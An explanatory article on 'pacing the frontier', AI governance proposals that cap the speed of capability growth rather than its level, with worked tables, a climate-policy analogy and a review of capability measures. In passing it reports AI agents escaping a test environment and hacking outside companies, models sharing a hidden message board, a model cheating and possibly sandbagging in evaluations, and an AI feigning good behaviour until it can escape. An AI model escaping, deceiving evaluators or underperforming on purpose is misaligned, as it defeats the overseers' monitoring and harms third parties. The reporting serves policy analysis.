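# Limiting the speed of AI capability growth instead of its level

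## What does it mean to limit the speed of AI progress instead of its level?

Limiting the speed of AI progress is an AI governance proposal that would let developers keep building more capable systems, but only at a limited rate. Older proposals would instead forbid systems above a fixed level of capability. Both concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, which come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies release stronger models every few months. Supporters of a speed limit think this leaves too little time to find and fix one model's problems before the next arrives. Since mid-2026 they have called their idea "pacing the frontier". Some opponents fear that slowing down would let China take the lead, while others want development to stop completely.

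### Four rules on one curve

A system's capability level is how much it can do at a given moment, on a stated measure. A level cap forbids systems above a fixed capability, or above a fixed amount of training computation, which is easier to measure. A rate limit, or speed limit, restricts how fast capability, or an input to it, may grow. A safety gate lets developers take the next step only once they have met a stated safety condition, however long that takes. A pause halts growth for a time, so it is in effect a rate limit of zero.

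The table uses an invented example to show how differently these rules behave. Capability starts at 100 on some index and doubles every year if nobody interferes. The table shows the index under a level cap at 400; a rate limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is growth of about 1.6 times a year); a safety gate at 200, whose condition takes developers two years to meet; and a one-year pause that begins at 200.

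| Year | No rule | Level cap | Rate limit | Safety gate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 160 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 630 | 400 | 800 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 400 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,600 |

The level cap changes nothing for two years and then stops growth permanently. The rate limit slows growth from the first day, but the index still passes 400 in year 3 and keeps climbing, because a rate limit delays each level without ruling any out. It also lengthens each doubling from twelve months to eighteen. That matters to anyone worried about correction time, the time people need to notice a problem, understand it and put a working fix in place.

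The pause shifts the rest of the curve a year to the right, and each doubling afterwards again takes twelve months. The safety gate does the same, but nobody knows beforehand how long growth will stop. If developers never meet the condition, the gate becomes a level cap. In both columns, growth is assumed to resume at its old pace, but many critics of pauses expect it to be faster for a while as developers catch up.

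### Late, long and gradual

People call AI progress "slow" in three different senses. AI may reach a given level late. Its takeoff, the period in which it goes from roughly human-level to far beyond, may take a long time. Or the step size, the gain in capability from one model to the next, may be small.

Suppose that 400 on the same index is human level and 3,200 is far beyond it, and that takeoff is the climb from one to the other. With no rule, takeoff begins in year 2 and lasts three years. The one-year pause and the rate limit both delay its start to year 3, but it still lasts three years after the pause, while under the rate limit it lasts four and a half. Neither rule limits the size of each step. A developer could keep to the rate limit by releasing a model 12% better every quarter, or by releasing nothing for three years and then a model four times as capable. The average speed is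 the same, but finding the new model's faults would be a very different job in each case. A rate limit therefore needs a short accounting period, or a separate limit on step size, to keep progress gradual.

Advocates of pacing differ on which of these they mean. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. They wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI. Their definition concerns dates, while the policy writer Anton Leicht defined pacing as choosing how fast development proceeds. The one-year pause in the table satisfies the AI Futures definition but does not change the speed of development after it ends.

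### Leicht's three types of pacing

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Leicht complained that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice, and sorted the possible meanings into input limits, safety gates and speed limits.

Input limits slow progress by restricting developers' resources, above all compute (computing power). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a version in which companies disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor checks the figures, and a rule limits the share that goes to research on new capabilities. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, by a year. Leicht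 found such limits easy to measure and agree to, but also easy to game. Limiting an input also slows progress without holding it to a set speed, because researchers who find better methods can get more capability out of the same chips.

With safety gates, AI progress moves only as fast as the safety work allows. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, described the version popular in the industry. A company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and if outside auditors remain unconvinced, it must halt development until it has answered their objections. Westover opposed this scheme, arguing that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve models on unprincipled grounds.

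Speed limits, in Leicht's sense, allow only a limited amount of progress at a time, whether or not anyone has shown a particular model to be unsafe. He thought that pacing that lasts would combine all three types in sequence. His speed limits are narrower than rate limits as defined above. A rule on how fast training computation may grow is a rate limit, but Leicht would class it under inputs.

Leicht also distinguished pacing from safety regulation, which is easily confused with it. Someone can want strict safety tests without a general slowdown, or oppose the tests and still want slower progress because it gives cyberdefenders and legislators time to react. He thought pacing might even suit technology enthusiasts, whose worst case is a government that becomes alarmed by the speed of AI and seizes control of the industry. He considered a pause a blunder because developers would have to resume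 later from a worse position.

### A climate policy with both kinds of limit

A level cap and a rate limit can work together, and climate policy has a worked example. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a scientific body that advises the federal government, derived both in its statement for the first UN climate conference in Berlin, *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995).

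To set a limit on the temperature level, the council started with the range in which present-day ecosystems took shape. The lowest global mean temperature of the last ice age was 10.4 °C, and the highest of the warm period before it was 16.1 °C. The council added half a degree of tolerance at each end, which gave a window from 9.9 to 16.6 °C. The global mean was then 15.3 °C, which left room for 1.3 °C of further warming.

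The council limited the rate of warming to 0.2 °C per decade, reasoning that the cost of adapting depends on how fast the climate changes. It assumed that this cost rises with the square of the rate and that, at 0.2 °C per decade, the cost reaches 5% of the world's annual economic output, the most the council thought society could bear. It called assumptions of this kind an educated guess.

The two limits interact near the top of the window. Over the last degree, the permitted rate of warming shrinks with the square root of the distance left. It is 0.1 °C per decade a quarter of a degree below the cap, and zero at the cap. The council also calculated that if emissions kept growing, the climate would reach the edge of the permitted zone in less than 30 years, and the world would then have to cut emissions by about 40% within a few years. A cap on level alone doesn't limit how fast the cap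 is approached, so stopping there may require a more abrupt slowdown than anyone can manage.

In 1999 Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, restated the cap as the now-famous 2 °C above the preindustrial level and kept the rate limit of 0.2 °C per decade. In their model the cap limits carbon dioxide emissions over the very long run to about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon. The rate limit, with a smooth emissions path, allows only 370 billion tonnes of that by 2050 and 585 billion by 2100. The Paris Agreement of 2015 limits total warming but not warming per decade, so only the level limit became international policy. Even so, the council had an agreed way to measure temperature, while AI policy has no agreed way to measure capability.

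### From a pause letter to pacing

Proposals to limit AI began with caps on its level. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter proposing a temporary level cap. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but the labs did not stop. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from halting. In 2025 the institute gathered over 50,000 signatories, by the AI Safety Newsletter's count, for another level cap, a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

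Nardo (2023) proposed a rate limit on 30 March, within days of the 2023 letter, in a specialist forum post titled *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. He modelled it on the 2 °C climate target and proposed that training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compared with about 0.5 at the time. Speed did not become a political subject until three years later.

By then AI companies were reporting that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a study of its progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The length of the tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. The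 typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The company did not think full recursive self-improvement had arrived or was inevitable. A month later it cited this research as a reason to build tools for pacing frontier AI development.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

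A week after the disclosure, a letter gave the idea its name. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They warned of development that accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. American officials already had blunt means of holding models back. Export controls had taken two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks, and OpenAI had had to delay the full rollout of another model (Fortune, 2026).

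The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credited the letter's reach to its separation of preparing from acting, which let people sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Support among ordinary staff is harder to judge. Mowshowitz relayed a tally in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed. By 12 August the letter had 1,376 signatories, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026). Its writer summed up the request as slowing development until humans can be sure of controlling the models, but that would be a safety gate, which the signatories had not requested.

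On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

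His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

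Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment (whether they pursue what their makers intend) was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 show the faults that researchers need to study. He believed that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

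This argument is stronger for laboratory research than for institutions. The 2023 letter proposed using the six months to develop shared safety protocols and independent oversight, and neither had to wait for more capable models. Amodei's own first step is a form of independent oversight that companies could have begun to set up in 2023.

Musk, who heads the AI developer SpaceXAI, responded within about an hour that "Dario is right", and Altman wrote early that afternoon that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, presented his support as a surprise, saying he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these replies committed a company to a particular speed. David Sacks,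 a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know the call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies under them.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He expected that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slowdown, not one or two, and far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore argued that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious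 about an international agreement.

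## Can the speed of capability growth be measured?

A speed limit is enforceable only if someone can measure the speed. Inspectors can count training compute, but capability can grow without much more of it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. To measure capability itself, researchers mainly use the length of the tasks a model can complete, how accurately it predicts text, or an index that combines many tests.

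### Three measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, is informative only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index joins many benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one number for its capability, much as a chess player has an Elo rating. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores climb as models improve. The expected score is then:

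score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better should score 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, which lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. Speed on this measure is the number of points gained per year. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models without this ability, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

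METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures their capability by time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. The speed of growth is usually given as the time the horizon takes to double. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's figures, converted a doubling every 7 months into growth of about 3.3 times a year, and a doubling every 3.5 months into about 10 times a year.

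The measured speed also depends on the success rate used to define the time horizon. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon grew from 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 two months later, a gain of about 80%. The 80% horizon grew from 55 minutes to 70 minutes between the same two models, a gain of 27%.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. Developers later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is another way to express the same result. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure,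 on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a measure that companies could share. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record to start the exchange. Speed on this measure is the fall in loss per year.

### The same progress on three scales

Capability has no natural unit like the degree or the metre. In the invented example below, a developer's models gain two index points every year, and each index point doubles the length of the tasks they can complete. The test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the scores follow from the formula above.

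| Year | Index | Task length | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 15 minutes | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 1 hour | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 16 hours | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 64 hours | 98% |

Progress is perfectly steady on the index. In hours it looks like it accelerates sharply, with a gain of 45 minutes in the first year and 48 hours in the fourth. Test scores rise slowly at first, then quickly for two years, then barely at all. But counting errors instead of correct answers would show rapid progress in the last year, when errors fall more than sixfold.

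A legal limit would therefore restrain this developer at different times depending on the scale it uses. A ceiling of 20 percentage points a year on the test would restrain it in years 2 and 3 only. A ceiling of 10 extra hours a year would do so in years 3 and 4. A rule that task length may at most double in a year would apply in every year. The data are the same in each case, so they can't settle which limit to choose. That depends on which kind of gain the lawmaker thinks is dangerous.

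A limit on proportional growth only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. Nardo's proposed limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year works for compute, and would work for hours, because both have one. The ECI has no true zero, so a score of 160 doesn't represent twice the capability of a score of 80, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A percentage limit on ECI growth would therefore be meaningless.

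The same problem occurs with actual models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI scores of those two models rose from 126 to 153. Anyone watching only the loss would have thought that OpenAI had almost stopped making progress. Its progress came mainly from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

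In 2026 the disagreement reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall far faster than before, while the ECI showed no comparable break. On 5 December METR researchers hypothesized that the two measures diverged because models differ in how well they use many output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss depends on predicting one token at a time, whereas most tests let a model write at length before it answers.

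### Has progress accelerated?

The evidence is strongest for an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later data. Growth had sped up in the ECI, the time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines fitted best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models.

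The fourth measure, an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. On this test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI had just a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But it also pointed out that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

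Whether AI accelerated again in late 2025 is more contested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and use of AI. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

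The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds internal tests. From October 2025, its scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the first case, 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, and in the second, 1.4 probably understates it.

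METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that guess in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain the change, and the slope of Anthropic's roughly doubled about a year later. The writer argued that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

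According to both accounts, Anthropic sped up, but the public scores alone are not enough to determine why. The cause matters because a new training method might raise the speed once, whereas AI that helps build better AI might keep raising it.

The sharpest measured acceleration comes from OpenAI's loss data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished code from the company's codebase. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The faster period covers only about nine months.

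Loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that models' abilities are growing seven times as fast, and the new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thought most of the speedup had an ordinary explanation, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used its spare compute. If so, some of the speed is delayed progress arriving all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its test set is small.

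In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI was not significantly speeding up its own progress, although it wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

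However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements can be true, because if each advance is harder to find than the last, AI assistance may be what keeps the index rising at a steady rate. Outsiders cannot check this, because the index is Google DeepMind's own.

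### What distorts the measurements

Benchmarks stop measuring progress once models approach the highest achievable score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would require cheating. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results, and a regulator relying on the exam would have concluded that progress had stopped.

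METR's time horizon has the same problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that month's leading model already had an estimated 50% horizon of about twelve hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to do them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests in November and found that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. METR also warned that Anthropic's internal benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

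Developers can also train their models for the tests. They currently want high scores, so benchmarks are likely to overstate how well a model does on work that resembles them less closely. A speed limit would reverse the incentive, because a developer close to the limit would want its model to look weak. The developer could run the tests with less computing time, or postpone some of the training until after the inspection.

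A model might deliberately underperform in an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, but the review also caught the model cheating many times. Such checks depend on the model's written reasoning being honest. METR also had OpenAI fill in a checklist meant to show that the results were not misleading, so METR's confidence in them relied partly on the company's word.

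Outsiders often see a model late or never. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably infer a single jump, with no lasting change in speed. Once METR added unreleased models, that explanation no longer fit the data, and the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper slope also fit the scores quite well. A speed limit that applied only to released models would miss the systems that companies use for their own research.

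Even inspectors with full access may be unable to publish what they find. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, a risk that a regulator with legal powers to inspect would not face.

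### What could a law rely on?

The ECI is too imprecise for a tight legal limit. Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5 is 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, that interval spans more than five months of progress. A company accused of exceeding a quarterly limit could reasonably argue that the excess was noise. Scores also change when Epoch AI updates the index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one version of the data and 153.1 in another. The index could support a rule against very large jumps, or a limit averaged over a year or more, provided the law fixed the version in advance.

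The time horizon is easier for lawmakers to understand but no more stable. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The measured speed rose by about a quarter though the models' abilities had not changed, so a developer could have gone from complying with a speed limit to breaking it. The time horizon is better suited to helping regulators decide when to look more closely than to setting a legal limit.

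A threshold on an uncertain measure can fail when the estimate is close to it, because whoever does the measuring then decides whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research show this problem. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In its private report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it put the central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

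Pretraining loss is the best candidate for a legal limit because auditors can calculate it precisely and repeatably. They could keep the test text secret and measure loss on unreleased models. Comparing companies would be harder because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the result depends on the training data and on how each model divides text into tokens. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove part of that problem. Limiting how fast each company's own loss may fall would avoid more of it, as long as the company doesn't change its methods to make the fall look slower.

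The larger problem is that such a law would limit pretraining rather than capability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2026 study of how training results predict test results, described the relationship between loss and task performance as far more complex than the simple formulas for loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) showed that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

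Kaplan feared that a limit on loss alone would also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. He wanted to combine loss data with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. A narrow legal limit on pretraining could then be based on loss, and the other measures would give regulators grounds to investigate a company even if it kept within that limit.

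## Why would slower growth make problems easier to correct?

In August 2026 *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, found three claims in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. AI companies are close to fully automating their research, this automation would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. The claim about slowing down needs an argument of its own, because a speed limit delays dangerous systems without ruling them out. Its supporters expect people to correct more faults along the way, for these reasons:

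1. Serious problems appear first in a milder form.
2. People notice the milder form.
3. They can fix it before it does serious harm.
4. The fix still works on the next, more capable system.
5. Slower growth allows more rounds of noticing and fixing for each gain in capability.

### Where the argument could fail

Google DeepMind accepted much of this reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). For most risks it recommended a strategy of "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and tightens its safeguards where harm occurs. It considered this strategy inadequate for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. During the Manhattan Project, for example, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation because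 they could not have learned of the danger from a smaller accident.

A serious AI failure might also happen without a milder one coming first. An AI that wanted to escape human control would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, and a sudden jump in capability could skip the warning stage. But some dangers seem to come with warnings. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles a small version of the internet takeover that Amodei fears, and it happened before any system could carry out a full takeover.

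People can miss a problem even when there are signs of it. In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagined a software executive who rewards programmers when fewer error messages reach the manager's dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. Wentworth saw the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's behaviour and training favours whatever they rate highly. This training removes the faults that raters see and leaves the ones they overlook. He granted that real organisations constantly hide problems without ending the world, but he thought the world had survived only because 20th-century technology made it hard to wipe out humanity.

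His essay also describes someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, shares the design online, and never thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. More time would not help that person, but it would give other people longer to ask the question. Some faults also take a while to find. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and the company detected this only after the Hugging Face hack. With slower growth, capability would have increased less during those months.

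Once people have found a fault, they still need to know how to repair it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Extra time helps if the obstacle is unfinished research, but much less if a company has a fix and won't use it for fear of losing customers.

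A fix may also stop working as systems improve. Some safety arguments rely on the model being unable to cause severe harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that such arguments might soon stop applying. Training that relies on human judgement can also fail, because people may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, just as most people could not judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo. The company hoped to address this by having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Such a method is more likely to keep working on the next model if capabilities grow in small steps, because successive models are then more alike. But nobody can safely test such methods on a system that is strong enough to seize control.

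Finally, developers have to use the extra time well. A company that spends three years building one much stronger model gets no extra chances to correct problems that appear in real use. Researchers must also have models worth studying, which Amodei thought they lacked in 2023.

The argument can work for some problems even if its five premises don't all hold for others. If they hold for security flaws but fail for deception, slower growth still leaves developers with fewer security flaws. But success in correcting security flaws wouldn't be evidence that developers can correct deception.

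### How far does capability grow before a fix arrives?

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how speed and correction time interact. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and that correction time is L months. Between the appearance of a fault and the arrival of a working fix, capability grows by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

The table gives this factor for several speeds. Anthropic reported that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every four months, and Nardo's proposed limit for training runs is equivalent to a doubling every 18 months.

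| Capability doubles every | Fix takes 2 months | Fix takes 6 months | Fix takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 18 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If a fault takes six months to correct and capability doubles every four months, systems will be 2.8 times as capable when the fix arrives as they were when the fault appeared. If capability doubles once a year, they will be 1.4 times as capable. Keeping the factor under 1.5 requires a doubling time of at least 10.3 months.

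Only the ratio of L to D matters. A developer whose systems double every four months can reduce the factor from 2.8 to 1.4 either by slowing to a doubling every twelve months or by cutting correction time from six months to two. Faster correction can therefore substitute for slower growth, and Google DeepMind's plan depends on this. The company thought that AI might accelerate its own development so much that people would have very little calendar time to react, so it planned to use AI to speed up safety work as well. A rapid leap in capability would then be less sudden relative to the amount of human and AI thinking that had gone into preparing for it.

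Correcting faults faster is hard because AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose the six months consist of two to notice the fault, two to understand it and two to build the fix. If AI made building the fix instantaneous, correction would still take four months, and capability would double in that time. To keep capability from growing by a factor of 1.5 or more during correction, the whole process would have to take less than about ten weeks. AI also speeds up capability research. If it halves both the correction time and the doubling time, capability still grows by the same factor during correction. So if METR is right that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast, the company must correct faults in half the time to avoid falling further behind.

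Faults may also have to wait for the same few specialists. Suppose each doubling of capability brings one serious fault, and the specialists fix one fault at a time, taking six months for each. If capability doubles every four months, six faults have appeared by month 24 and the specialists have fixed three. If it doubles once a year, the sixth fault appears in month 72, and the specialists have already fixed the other five. The systems are equally capable at those two points, but the faster developer has three times as many unfixed faults.

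The factor stays above one at any speed above zero. A forum user in the debate over *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* considered this a fatal flaw in a speed limit. The user argued that the outlook is hopeless if the strongest existing systems are always more complex than the strongest ones people understand. Progress should therefore halt at each step until scientists broadly agree that they understand the current systems, which would amount to a series of safety gates. The user is right that a speed limit narrows the gap without closing it. A narrow gap is good enough for faults that can wait for the next version, such as a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, but not for more urgent ones, such as an agent's ability to escape its developer's control.

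The model also assumes that correction time stays the same. If faults in more capable systems take longer to find and understand, the same speed limit gives less protection each year, and regulators would have to tighten it.

### What is waiting worth?

Economists have a related argument about irreversible decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop natural land when its future value is unknown. It shows that the chance to learn more adds to the value of waiting. Economists now call this added value quasi-option value.

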